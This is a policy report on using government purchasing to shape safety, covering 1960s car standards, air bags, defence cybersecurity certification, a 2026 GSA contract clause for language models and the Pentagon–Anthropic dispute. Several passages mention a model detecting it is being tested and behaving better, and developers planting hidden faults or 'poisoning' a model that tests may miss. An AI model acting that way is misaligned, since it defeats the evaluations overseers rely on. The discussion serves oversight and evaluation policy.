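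The standards covered parts such as brakes, tyres, door latches, mirrors and steering columns. A rigid column could impale the driver in a collision, so engineers designed one that collapsed. The later national standard, a rewrite of GSA's, sets a test for this. When a block shaped like a human body hits the steering wheel at 15 miles per hour, the force on its chest must not exceed 2,500 pounds. A laboratory can run that test and get a clear pass or fail.

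Carmakers had begun work on some safety features before national standards required them. *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978) found that carmakers had worked on energy-absorbing steering columns for more than eight years before the national standard. Wipers and door latches that met the later standards were already on all ordinary cars. Time reported that General Motors made collapsible columns and separate front and rear brakes standard on all its 1967 models, and that its competitors also adopted the columns. Time's *The Safety Lines* found both features on almost all of that year's new cars, a year before any national standard applied.

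### The effect of buying and the effect of the law

The government bought too few vehicles to explain this. It owned about 425,000 commercial cars and trucks in 1977, according to *Vehicle Warranties* (1977), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. If it replaced a fifth of them each year, it bought 85,000 vehicles annually, less than 1% of the roughly nine million cars sold each year in the late 1960s. The replacement rate is a guess, but even if it were twice as high, the government's share would be below 2%.

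Carmakers also faced pressure from states and Congress. About 30 states required front seat belts in new cars by the 1966 model year. At Senate hearings in July 1965, weeks after GSA issued its list, Abraham Ribicoff and Robert Kennedy pressed the companies to make the same devices standard, or at least available, for all buyers. By then, General Motors had promised six more standard features for its 1966 cars, including padded dashboards. Time's *Steps Toward Safety* attributed that promise to demands from Congress.

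Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, an attack on the car industry, in November 1965, and General Motors admitted the following March that it had ordered an investigation of him. According to *A Moment in Time*, an official history (Weingroff 2021), the scandal made the book a bestseller and helped the supporters of a national safety law. President Johnson signed the law on 9 September 1966. Carmakers planning their 1967 models could see that regulation was likely, so they had good reason to add the features regardless of what the government bought.

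GSA's clearest contribution was a set of standards that the new regulator could copy, because Congress had left the regulator little time to write its own. Of the first 22 national car standards, 16 derived wholly or partly from GSA's, according to a table by Bunch and Kubacki. A retired industry official said the industry disliked only one of the 22, a rule on wheel nuts and discs that had no research behind it. Although this is one person's assessment, it suggests that borrowing standards the companies already knew made the law easier to accept.

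GAO's *Effectiveness, Benefits, and Costs of Federal Safety Standards* (1976) estimated that safety improvements in cars of the 1966 to 1970 model years saved about 28,000 lives by the end of 1974. It used accident records to compare older cars with newer ones, and found 15 to 25% fewer deaths and serious injuries in the 1966 to 1968 models. Of these, only the 1968 models had to meet the national standards, so part of the gain probably came before the standards. But GAO grouped the three years together, and state seat belt laws were having their effect at the same time, so its figures can't isolate the effect of government buying. GSA's buying rules may have contributed, but only the law could stop a manufacturer from dropping a feature that private buyers didn't want to pay for.

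The government also had trouble getting companies to sell to it. Early in 1968, GSA wanted 3,177 sedans and received one bid, from American Motors. *Government's Costly Requirements for Its Own Cars Hindering Sales* (Walberg, 1968) reported GSA's explanation that the law capped the price at $1,500 a car, while dealers were paying more than $1,900 for similar models. Ribicoff hinted at an undeclared boycott by the three largest manufacturers. The price cap is enough to explain the single bid, but in either case those manufacturers could afford to lose the order.

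GSA seems to have stopped setting stricter standards once the national ones existed. In June 1970, the National Transportation Safety Board's *Roles of General Services Administration and Department of Transportation* examined how the two agencies divided the work and recommended that GSA "again undertake" advanced standards, above the legal minimum, for the cars it bought. *Title 40, §17102* of the U.S. Code still requires GSA to set standards for government cars.

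### Five thousand Fords with air bags

In the 1980s the government used a single order to keep air bags from being abandoned. Carmakers had fought for years against a rule requiring "passive restraints", meaning air bags or seat belts that fasten themselves. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator that grew out of the 1966 law, withdrew the rule in 1981. NHTSA's head, Raymond Peck, then asked the companies to offer air bags voluntarily. General Motors and Chrysler showed little interest, but Ford still had a mothballed pilot plant. Peck and Ford's safety director worked out a plan for GSA to request bids for 5,000 compact cars with driver's-side air bags.

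Ford announced in April 1984 that it would supply the cars, a version of its Tempo. NHTSA paid the extra cost of about $1,050 per car, or some $5.3 million in all, according to GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984). Albaum writes that NHTSA paid $7,000 per car, but that was probably the price of the whole vehicle. GSA later paid $12 million for another 1,500 cars, or $8,000 each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags*.

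GAO warned that the project was too small to measure how many deaths and injuries air bags prevent. It could show whether Ford could produce them, whether they were reliable and whether drivers would accept them. In *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989*, Roberts (1989) counted 167 crashes in which air bags inflated, in government Tempos and in police cars retrofitted with air bags. Nobody in those crashes had a severe or critical injury, though 14 drivers and two front-seat passengers had moderate or serious ones. Two bags inflated without a crash, both in parked, empty cars. One driver died when a Tempo hit a heavy truck at a closing speed of about 95 miles per hour, which destroyed the car's electrical system before the bag could inflate.

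Ford also offered the air bag to the public for more than $800, but by May 1987 it had sold private customers only 1,453 cars with one. The government had bought more than three times as many in its first order alone.

Regulation did far more to bring air bags into ordinary cars. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that NHTSA's withdrawal of the rule was arbitrary. On 11 July 1984 the transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, signed an order requiring air bags or automatic belts by 1989, as Automotive Fleet's *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years* (2004) recounts. Most manufacturers planned to use the belts, which were cheaper. In March 1987 the department encouraged air bags by agreeing that, until September 1993, a car with one on the driver's side alone would satisfy the rule. Ford, which had asked for this change, expected to fit air bags to most of its American-made family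 cars by the 1990 model year. General Motors said it might fit them to nearly three million cars by 1992.

Albaum, who sat on the board of an insurers' institute that campaigned for air bags, gives Peck's projects some credit for making air bags available before Dole's rule took effect. But Mercedes-Benz was already selling them without an order from GSA. Still, $5.3 million was a modest price to keep a large manufacturer working on air bags when no rule required it.

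### Contractors who checked themselves

Inspectors can crash a car to see how well it protects the driver, but they can't tell from a finished aircraft part whether its maker's computers are secure. A spy who breaks into those computers may steal the part's design. The Pentagon therefore wrote NIST's security requirements into its contracts for suppliers that handle sensitive but unclassified information, and compliance became mandatory by 2017.

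At first, suppliers only had to state that they complied. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites evidence that many did not. A 2019 audit of nine contractors found many required controls missing, including some of the most basic. In 2022, a Pentagon report on audits of 117 suppliers found hundreds of unmet requirements. In a survey of 300 defence suppliers that year, 70% claimed to comply based on their own assessments, but only 13% met the minimum. Similarly, auditors in Gujarat who were chosen by polluters passed plants that broke the limit.

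The Defense Department had also neglected its own responsibilities. Its inspector general found in 2019 that officials had failed to mark documents as sensitive, so contractors did not know how to handle them, and that nobody was verifying the security of contractors' networks. The department did not set training requirements for its own staff until 2020, three years after the rules became mandatory for contractors. In 2023 the inspector general found that staff still weren't consistently completing the training.

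After the 2019 audit, the Pentagon created three levels of assessment. A supplier's self-assessment gave low confidence, a review of its security plan and an interview gave medium confidence, and a visit to check its controls gave high confidence. The department also proposed a much stricter programme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which most suppliers would need an outside inspection before winning a contract.

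Suppliers objected to the cost and paperwork. Frank Kendall, who later became secretary of the Air Force, argued that private assessors would in effect decide who could bid, and that this was the government's job. The proposal drew 850 public comments. The Pentagon then cut the number of suppliers needing outside assessment from 221,286 to 78,085 and supervised the assessors more closely.

A later draft of the rule estimated that self-assessment would cost a company about $14,300 a year, and outside assessment and certification about $37,000. Across roughly 80,000 companies, the difference comes to $1.8 billion a year. These figures leave out the cost of securing the networks. A supplier with $20 million of defence work would spend less than 0.2% of it on certification, but one with $200,000 would spend more than 18% and might well stop selling to the Pentagon.

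The final rules, which the department issued in 2024 and 2025, have three levels:

- Level 1 has 15 basic requirements, and suppliers assess themselves every year.
- Level 2 has NIST's 110 requirements for sensitive information. Some suppliers may assess themselves, but others need an outside assessor every three years.
- Level 3 adds 24 requirements against the most capable attackers, and government staff do the assessment.

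The Pentagon began putting these levels into contracts on 10 November 2025, mostly with self-assessment. Under its schedule, outside certification was to become a general condition on 10 November 2026 for contracts that need it, and the full programme was to be in place two years later. The government will thus have taken about seven years from finding that self-certification had failed to requiring something better on a large scale.

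### One assessment for many agencies

Outside assessment has gone more smoothly for cloud computing. Under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), a third-party auditor examines a company's cloud service and sends a report to the company and the government. The company hires the auditor, as AI developers will in Illinois, but officials decide whether the service may handle government data.

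Other agencies can then use the same report when deciding whether to buy the service. If an assessment costs $1 million and 20 agencies rely on it, that is $50,000 per agency, and none of them needs its own team to repeat the work. However, any mistake the auditor makes can affect all 20 agencies.

Schoemaker attributes FedRAMP's wider acceptance to the smaller number of audits and to the government keeping the final decision. It also helps that FedRAMP assesses products, because many customers can use a cloud service that has been audited once, whereas each parts maker's network needs its own audit.

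### Which lessons carry over to AI

Schoemaker wants the government to sort AI systems by risk, pay for outside audits only where the risk justifies them, and train its buyers before the rules take effect. A central office would support the assessments, and officials would keep the final decision. The federal guidance Schoemaker wrote about has since been replaced, but the advice addresses the Pentagon's mistakes well, especially the late training.

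Buying rules depend on having a standard precise enough to test. In 1967 the car regulator considered limiting the pressure on a driver's chest as well as the force, but dropped the idea after manufacturers objected. Volkswagen questioned whether anyone could measure the pressure accurately. AI buyers have the same problem with most of what they care about. NIST's framework for managing AI risk is voluntary and, as Schoemaker notes, imposes no requirements and defines no levels of risk. An AI model might also detect that it is being tested and behave better during the test, a problem that doesn't arise when crash-testing a steering column.

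The Pentagon found with NIST's security requirements that a precise standard is of little use if nobody checks compliance. Schoemaker is optimistic about outside auditors for AI because suppliers usually deliver it as a product, like a cloud service. This optimism is reasonable when the auditor is checking whether a filter works in the version an agency buys. It is less convincing when safety depends on how the developer protects the model's parameters or uses the model internally, because the auditor would then have to inspect the company, as CMMC's assessors do. A developer can also change its model after the audit, so even a product assessment may soon be out of date.

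The government's threat not to buy may be weaker for AI than it was for cars. Schoemaker puts all federal contracts at more than $760 billion a year, but AI contracts at only $3.3 billion in 2022, less than 0.5% of that total. AI spending has surely grown, but only a few companies make the strongest models, and an agency that rejects one of them may have to accept a less capable system. The Pentagon has a similar problem when the only supplier of a part it needs has poor security. Even GSA, which had more choice of cars, ended up with a single bidder.

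Even a small buyer can influence what everyone else gets if making a separate version is expensive. Carmakers depend on mass production, so a special steering column for government cars would have made little sense. AI developers can vary their products much more cheaply. If an agency required Juniper, the invented model from earlier sections, to refuse all questions about nerve agents, the developer could switch on a stricter filter for that agency and leave the public version unchanged.

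A government that wants its purchases to protect other people should therefore set conditions on things the developer can't easily vary by customer. If the agency instead required strict controls on who can copy Juniper's parameters, every customer would benefit, because the same parameters run both versions. Requiring the developer to test the underlying model for dangerous abilities before release, and to fix what the tests found, would also benefit every customer.

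## The US contract clause for buying language models

The General Services Administration (GSA) spent much of 2026 writing a contract clause for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. GSA sets up contracts that other agencies can order from, so one clause can apply to suppliers across the civilian government. Clause 552.239-7001 took effect on 19 October. Most of it protects the government's data, but a few paragraphs cover how a model should answer, what the supplier must report when safeguards weaken, and the government's right to test the model or stop using it.

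### The budget office's instructions

The clause grew out of three memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that tells agencies how to carry out the president's policies. OMB issued two of them in April 2025. M-25-21 covers agencies' own use of AI and requires an impact assessment before they rely on it for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. M-25-22 covers buying AI and directs agencies to prefer American AI, avoid depending on one supplier, and stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. The law firm Bradley (2026) expected terms like GSA's to spread because M-25-22 applies to all agencies.

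In December 2025, OMB issued memo M-26-04 to carry out President Trump's July executive order against "woke AI". The order allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". Models should be truthful and admit uncertainty, and they should be neutral and not favour "ideological dogmas". OMB gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their buying rules, and GSA published its first draft on 6 March.

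The memoranda and the clause deal much more with data, competition and bias than with the dangers that AISI and the centre at NIST test for.

### The ban on refusals

GSA's draft of 6 March, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government a licence to use a supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose", much as the Pentagon was demanding in its dispute with Anthropic. It also banned the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but did not require the supplier to retrain the model or alter its weights.

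Suppose an agency buys Juniper, the invented model from earlier sections, and a toxicologist there asks it about nerve agents to plan the response to a poisoning. Juniper might refuse because its developer trained it to, or because a separate filter blocks the question. Under the March draft, the developer would probably have had to switch off the filter for this lawful request, but could have left the trained refusal alone. A developer that wanted to keep its safeguards would therefore have had a reason to train them into the model. That would be a poor reason to choose training over a filter, which is easier to test separately and to adjust for one customer.

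The law firm Baker Botts, in *GSA's New AI Clause*, summarised the draft as overriding suppliers' safety policies. An elected government can reasonably object to a private company deciding which lawful work its officials may do, but "lawful" is a low standard for a technology that few laws yet cover. Under the draft, an agency and its supplier could compromise by revising the licence for a particular order, although they could not revise the paragraphs on neutrality, testing and suspension.

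GSA released the draft as part of a routine update to its main catalogue of contracts, the Multiple Award Schedule, and at first allowed only two weeks for comments. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a response from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argued that the draft would undermine President Trump's own aims for AI. On 19 March, after requests from industry, GSA extended the deadline to 3 April and removed the clause from the update, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

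GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reported that GSA had narrowed the "any lawful Government purpose" licence, which had included the ban on refusals. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed the change.

### From draft to policy

GSA accepted comments on its June notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), until 3 August and received more than 75. In late September it issued the final text as a class deviation, which is an agency policy that departs from the published regulations for a whole class of contracts.

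The procedure comes from memo RGO-2026-01, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), which GSA's senior procurement executive signed in January to simplify the agency's buying rules. Staff may use a deviation immediately and must use it from its effective date. A deviation lasts until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation through formal rulemaking, which includes another round of public comment. Officers may choose to add it to existing contracts with "appropriate consideration", meaning an exchange of something of value. GSA does not expect to publish a marked-up comparison of its old and new rules, and encourages the public to make one with AI tools.

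| | March draft | Main change in June | In force from October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Purchases of AI capabilities | Contracts where a language model will process government data, with exceptions | Purchases where a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Licence and supplier's policies | Any lawful purpose; no refusals based on the supplier's own policies | Narrower licence | Clause overrides the supplier's conflicting policies and terms |
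| Ideological neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to make the model truthful and neutral | Model "must" be truthful and neutral | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Government testing | Automated assessments with the government's own benchmarks | No major change | Automated assessments, including for safety |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes performance issues | No major change | At any time |
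| Foreign control | American AI only, with no foreign components | Preference for American-controlled AI; incidental foreign components allowed | Contractors need not pass these conditions down for fully open models |
| Flow-down | Contractor answers for every AI provider | Duties depend on each company's role | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |

An agency can issue a deviation quickly and withdraw it just as quickly. GSA's car standards were based on an act of Congress, but this clause is based largely on an executive order and memoranda that a later president could revoke. GSA also planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November, which would cover many more suppliers than new contracts alone.

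Palantir, a software company that sells to many agencies, had asked GSA to withdraw the clause, partly because it thought GSA had no authority of its own to make a government-wide rule. The memo covers only GSA's own contracting, which weakens that objection. But so many agencies order through GSA that this may make little practical difference.

### Truth and neutrality as contract terms

The June draft was stricter about neutrality than the March one, which required suppliers to make "commercial efforts" towards the unbiased AI principles. Under the June draft, the model "must be truthful" and "must be a neutral, nonpartisan tool". The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected that no current model can guarantee truthful answers, so a careful supplier could break the contract through an ordinary error. The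 coalition also thought that words such as "ideological dogmas" gave officials nothing objective to test.

Suppose an official asks Juniper whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment, and it answers that economists disagree and that the effect depends on the size of the rise. If one administration considers that an honest account of the evidence, the next might still call it ideological, and the supplier could then lose the contract and also have to pay to remove the system.

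The clause that took effect in October requires "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA removed most of the references to unbiased AI principles, along with the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". GSA also capped what a supplier pays for decommissioning after a termination for cause at 25% of the order's value. The June draft left the percentage to each contracting officer, so bidders could not have compared the risk across contracts.

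Civil liberties groups were only partly relieved. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Center for Democracy & Technology were among four groups that had jointly objected to the principles. The government kept the right to assess models for "unsolicited ideological content". *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, supports testing for bias but does not know what that phrase means, and fears it could become a way to reject companies for political reasons. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor", though with less room to do so than under earlier drafts.

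Both concerns are reasonable. An agency could reduce them by publishing its criteria and a sample of its questions, even if it kept the other questions secret so that suppliers couldn't train on them.

### Suppliers that do not control the model

Many of industry's objections came from the number of companies between an agency and a model. Baker Botts gives the example of a firm with 200 employees that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The firm buys access to a model online and clicks to accept the developer's standard terms. Under the March draft, it would have been responsible for the developer's compliance with every part of the clause.

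The June draft let such a firm show that it had been diligent by either passing the relevant duties down to the companies behind the model or getting a signed statement from each that it had met them. The Coalition replied that neither would work, because large developers don't negotiate their standard terms with small customers or write individual statements for them. BSA, which represents software companies, complained that contractors could not "flow up" duties to developers.

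The Coalition proposed that GSA negotiate government terms directly with the leading developers and publish a list of accepted companies. This seems better for both sides. If 300 resellers each needed statements from five developers, they would have to make 1,500 requests, which GSA could replace with five agreements. GSA also has far more bargaining power than a firm with 200 employees.

GSA kept the flow-down but narrowed it. The clause now defines a subcontractor as a company in the supply chain that processes, transmits or handles government data. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* says a contractor must use best efforts to check its subcontractors, and can use flow-downs, subcontractors' statements and records of its checks to show compliance. The clause also no longer applies when contractors use AI only internally, such as to draft their own reports.

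This is fairer to the small firm, but GSA still relies on companies' word. When the Pentagon relied on defence suppliers to assess their own cybersecurity, far more of them claimed to comply than actually did. Statements from AI subcontractors may be no more reliable unless somebody checks a sample.

### Open models

A company can publish an open-weight model, which anyone may download, without knowing who uses it. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes how Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir objected to the June draft's treatment of such models. Nvidia argued that a publisher with no government contract could not take on the clause's duties, so the clause would in effect bar agencies from using that publisher's models. Palantir objected to the alternative, which would make platform companies like itself answerable for models they did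 not build. More than 230 companies had signed a letter in July defending open-weight models and warning that closed models are not automatically safe, because they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

Nvidia's Bruce Andrews wrote that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA's new definition of a subcontractor largely follows this principle. A model's publisher has no duties under the clause if a contractor downloads the model and runs it on its own servers, because the publisher never handles government data. If the contractor instead pays another company to run the model, that company has duties because it handles the data.

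The March draft also banned any AI component that a non-American entity had made or controlled. This would have been very hard to obey, because almost all modern software contains open-source parts written by people around the world. According to Holland & Knight (2026), under the June draft contractors had to "maximize" their use of models from companies that were incorporated in the United States and not subject to foreign governments' orders. No company under the influence of an adversary government could build or run the core of the system, but incidental foreign components were allowed.

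In October GSA added an exception for open-source components and "fully open" models, whose architecture, parameters, code and training data anyone can inspect. Contractors need not pass the conditions on foreign control down the supply chain for either. The exception does not cover "open-weight" models, whose developers publish the parameters but keep the training code and data private.

The distinction is sensible because an inspector who suspects that a developer planted a hidden fault can search the training data of a fully open model, but has much less to examine if only the parameters are available. Few leading developers publish all their training data, so the exception will probably help only a small number of models. It also removes only the duty to pass the conditions on, so a contractor building a service on a fully open Chinese model might still have to meet the conditions itself.

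### Data that the developer may not read

Keeping government data private can make a model harder to supervise. The March draft required "eyes off" handling, which let a supplier's staff look at government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. The government would see a log of each time they did. The June draft went further, calling for automated systems that kept people from seeing the data during normal operations.

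Developers sometimes have people read suspicious conversations, because automatic filters make mistakes. If an agency employee asked Juniper about poisons, a filter might flag the conversation, and a reviewer would have to decide whether the employee was planning a crime or doing toxicology research. The Coalition asked GSA whether the draft allowed human review for safety and abuse. In October GSA let companies that provide security, support and similar services see government data, but only as far as the contract requires. This probably covers safety reviewers, although a cautious developer might want GSA to confirm that in writing.

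The June draft also limited what developers could learn from problems they found, but only where the feedback contained government data and confidential information. The Coalition overstated this restriction when it claimed that a supplier that discovered a fault through government use could not fix it in its commercial product. The restriction could still matter for jailbreaks, because the clause counts prompts as government data. If somebody at an agency found a way round Juniper's safeguards, the engineers who needed to fix the public version might not be allowed to use the record of the jailbreak.

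Some usage data can reveal a secret without containing any text. If a regulator's staff sent 40,000 questions to a model in the week before a bank failed, the count alone might show that they had known of the trouble. Jessica Tillipman of George Washington University proposed a test for such records at a GSA hearing in July, and GSA adopted a very similar one. The clause now covers records that exist because the government used the model and that show, alone or together, how the government works or what it is doing.

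### Notice, testing and suspension

Four parts of the clause bear directly on safety.

- A contractor must tell the government within seven days about a material change that materially weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, increases bias, or makes the model less truthful or less capable.
- It must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours.
- The government may run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses.
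- The government may suspend its use of the model at any time.

The 72-hour rule is narrower than in June, when it covered "any known non-adherence". The Coalition had pointed out that the June wording would require contractors to report every late form. GSA widened the right to suspend by dropping the condition that linked suspension to unresolved performance issues. An agency that finds a dangerous fault can stop immediately, without first proving that the supplier broke the contract. It could also stop because it dislikes a model's politics, which adds to McSherry's worry about "ideological content".

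The right to test is probably the most valuable of the four. The centre at NIST relies on voluntary agreements to test American developers' unreleased models, whereas a supplier that accepts this clause must by contract allow assessments. The March draft was more detailed. It let the government test at any time with its own benchmarks and required the supplier to provide tools to run them automatically. It also counted the benchmarks as government data, so suppliers could not train on them.

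But the clause gives only a right to test the product as the agency uses it, after purchase and with its safeguards on. It does not require anyone to run a test, and the NIST centre, which has agreed to help GSA with evaluation, has little money to spare.

### An update that loosens refusals

Suppose a software firm sells a benefits agency a search tool that runs on Juniper. On 2 March, Juniper's developer updates the model because users complained that it refused to answer too many harmless questions. The new version is more helpful but also answers some requests for hacking advice that the old one refused.

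The developer handles the agency's data on its servers, so it counts as a subcontractor, and the firm should have required it to give notice. If the developer considers the change an improvement, it may say nothing. The firm reads about the change in a technical post on 16 March. In both drafts, the seven days began when the contractor identified the change. If they still do, the firm has until 23 March, three weeks after the update, to tell the agency. The Coalition warned in August that contractors often hear about such changes only from release notes.

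The firm must also decide whether the change is material. The wording uses "material" twice, so a contractor could argue that either the change or its effect on safeguards was minor. If GSA kept the details that both drafts required, a firm that reports must explain what changed and why, how the change was evaluated, and what new risks it brings. If the firm knows it should have reported but misses the deadline, the failure may itself be a material violation, which it must report within another 72 hours.

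The agency does not have to wait for any of this. Suppose it runs the same 500 harmful test requests every night. The old version refused 475 of them (95%), and on the night of 2 March the new one refuses 400 (80%). Chance would almost never produce a fall that large, so the agency can suspend the tool the next morning and investigate afterwards. Smaller changes take more requests to detect. If the refusal rate fell from 95% to 93%, the agency would need about 2,200 requests in each test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running that many short requests would still cost little, although somebody has to write them and check how the answers are scored.

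A suspension protects only the agency. Juniper's other customers keep the looser version, and this contract does not require the developer to restore the old one.

A contractor that runs a downloaded model on its own servers has less of this problem, because the model doesn't change until the contractor installs a new version. The contractor can test the new version first and keep the old one if the refusals have weakened.

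### What a supplier can sell without

A supplier can comply with the clause without testing whether its model can help someone make a weapon or attack a computer network. It needs neither an outside audit nor the kind of published safety framework that California and Illinois require from large developers. An agency can ask for documents about a model's limitations and testing, but the drafts limited this to "existing commercial documentation", so a developer that had done no safety tests would have had no test results to hand over.

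The duty to report weaker safeguards has the same gap. The clause compares a model with its own past behaviour, so a careless developer is held to a lower standard than a careful one. If a model never had a filter for questions about nerve agents, for example, its supplier doesn't have to report that the filter is missing.

GSA could answer that it was asked to protect data and carry out the order on bias, and that a long list of safety duties would drive away suppliers. The industry groups already thought the clause was too burdensome. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, which represents technology companies, said parts of even the October version could "hamper" firms from selling to the government. But the largest developers must already publish a safety framework under California's law, so attaching it to a bid would cost them almost nothing. Tests for dangerous capabilities would cost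 more, and agencies would ask for them under proposals for a safety review before a contract is awarded. GSA could add either requirement in the formal rulemaking it has promised.

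## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over contract limits

GSA narrowed its "any lawful Government purpose" licence after suppliers objected. The Pentagon wanted similar wording from Anthropic. When the company refused to drop its last two limits on military use, the government tried to cut it off from every federal agency and defence contractor. Two courts have since disagreed about whether that was legal.

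### Two limits on Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Most of what is known about what followed comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

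Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave its ordinary customers. These terms allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human involvement. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits and couldn't see what military users typed, so it relied on them to keep to the contract.

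In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing using Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because Hegseth would be treating Claude as too dangerous to use in the first case and as essential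 in the second.

- 26 February: Amodei announces that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.
- 27 February: President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declares that no company doing business with the military may have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.
- 2 March: Emil Michael, the under secretary who is negotiating with Anthropic, writes a four-page memo on the risk.
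- 3 March: Hegseth signs the formal designation.
- 4 March: Anthropic receives it. That morning Michael also emails Amodei about the contract, writing "I think we are very close here."
- 5 or 6 March (the two courts give different dates): the Pentagon's chief information officer orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### Two laws and two lawsuits

A supply chain risk designation lets an agency exclude a supplier's products from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Hegseth relied on two laws. Section 3252, which Congress passed in 2010, protects the Pentagon's national security systems, such as those for intelligence and weapons. Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to Lawfare, an exclusion under the 2018 Act could cover all federal contracts, and only one use of either law had been publicly reported.

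Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March. CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that Anthropic needed two lawsuits because only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear cases under the 2018 Act.

| | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
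| Court | District court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| What the definition covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Acts that sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system |
| First ruling | 26 March: judge blocks the designation | 8 April: judges leave the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |

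### The ruling in San Francisco

In March, Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* quotes Lin as saying they looked like "classic First Amendment retaliation", meaning punishment for constitutionally protected speech. Semafor noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose other suppliers. In August, Lin made the ruling final and gave fuller reasons.

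Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic answered that a model on the Pentagon's systems doesn't change by itself, and that the company cannot access, alter or disable it. A new version goes into use only after the Pentagon and its cloud providers have tested it. The government offered no evidence against this. It dropped the claim about interference during an operation and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

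Lin relied heavily on those tests, perhaps too heavily. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports suggest that hidden behaviour in a model is hard to rule out, so the tests might miss a fault that somebody planted on purpose. But any supplier could plant one, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. Anthropic differed from other suppliers because it had asked questions and criticised the Pentagon in public.

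That was not enough for section 3252, which Lin read as covering secret sabotage by an adversary. A company that openly insists on its contract terms is not doing that. The law also requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures and tell Congress why they would not work. In his letters to Congress, Hegseth said none were available but discussed no alternatives. The Pentagon's own rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company.

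The government argued that it would have acted the same way over the contract terms alone. Lin didn't accept this, because the Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's limits for two years without calling them a security risk. In his memo, Michael also held the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" against it. At a hearing, a government lawyer wouldn't say whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the President would be unconstitutional. The government admitted that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors' commercial dealings with Anthropic.

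Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything, except its claim that Trump had exceeded his own powers.

### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict.

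On 25 September, in case No. 26-1049, the court upheld the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes their finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing Claude's continued use as a national security risk.

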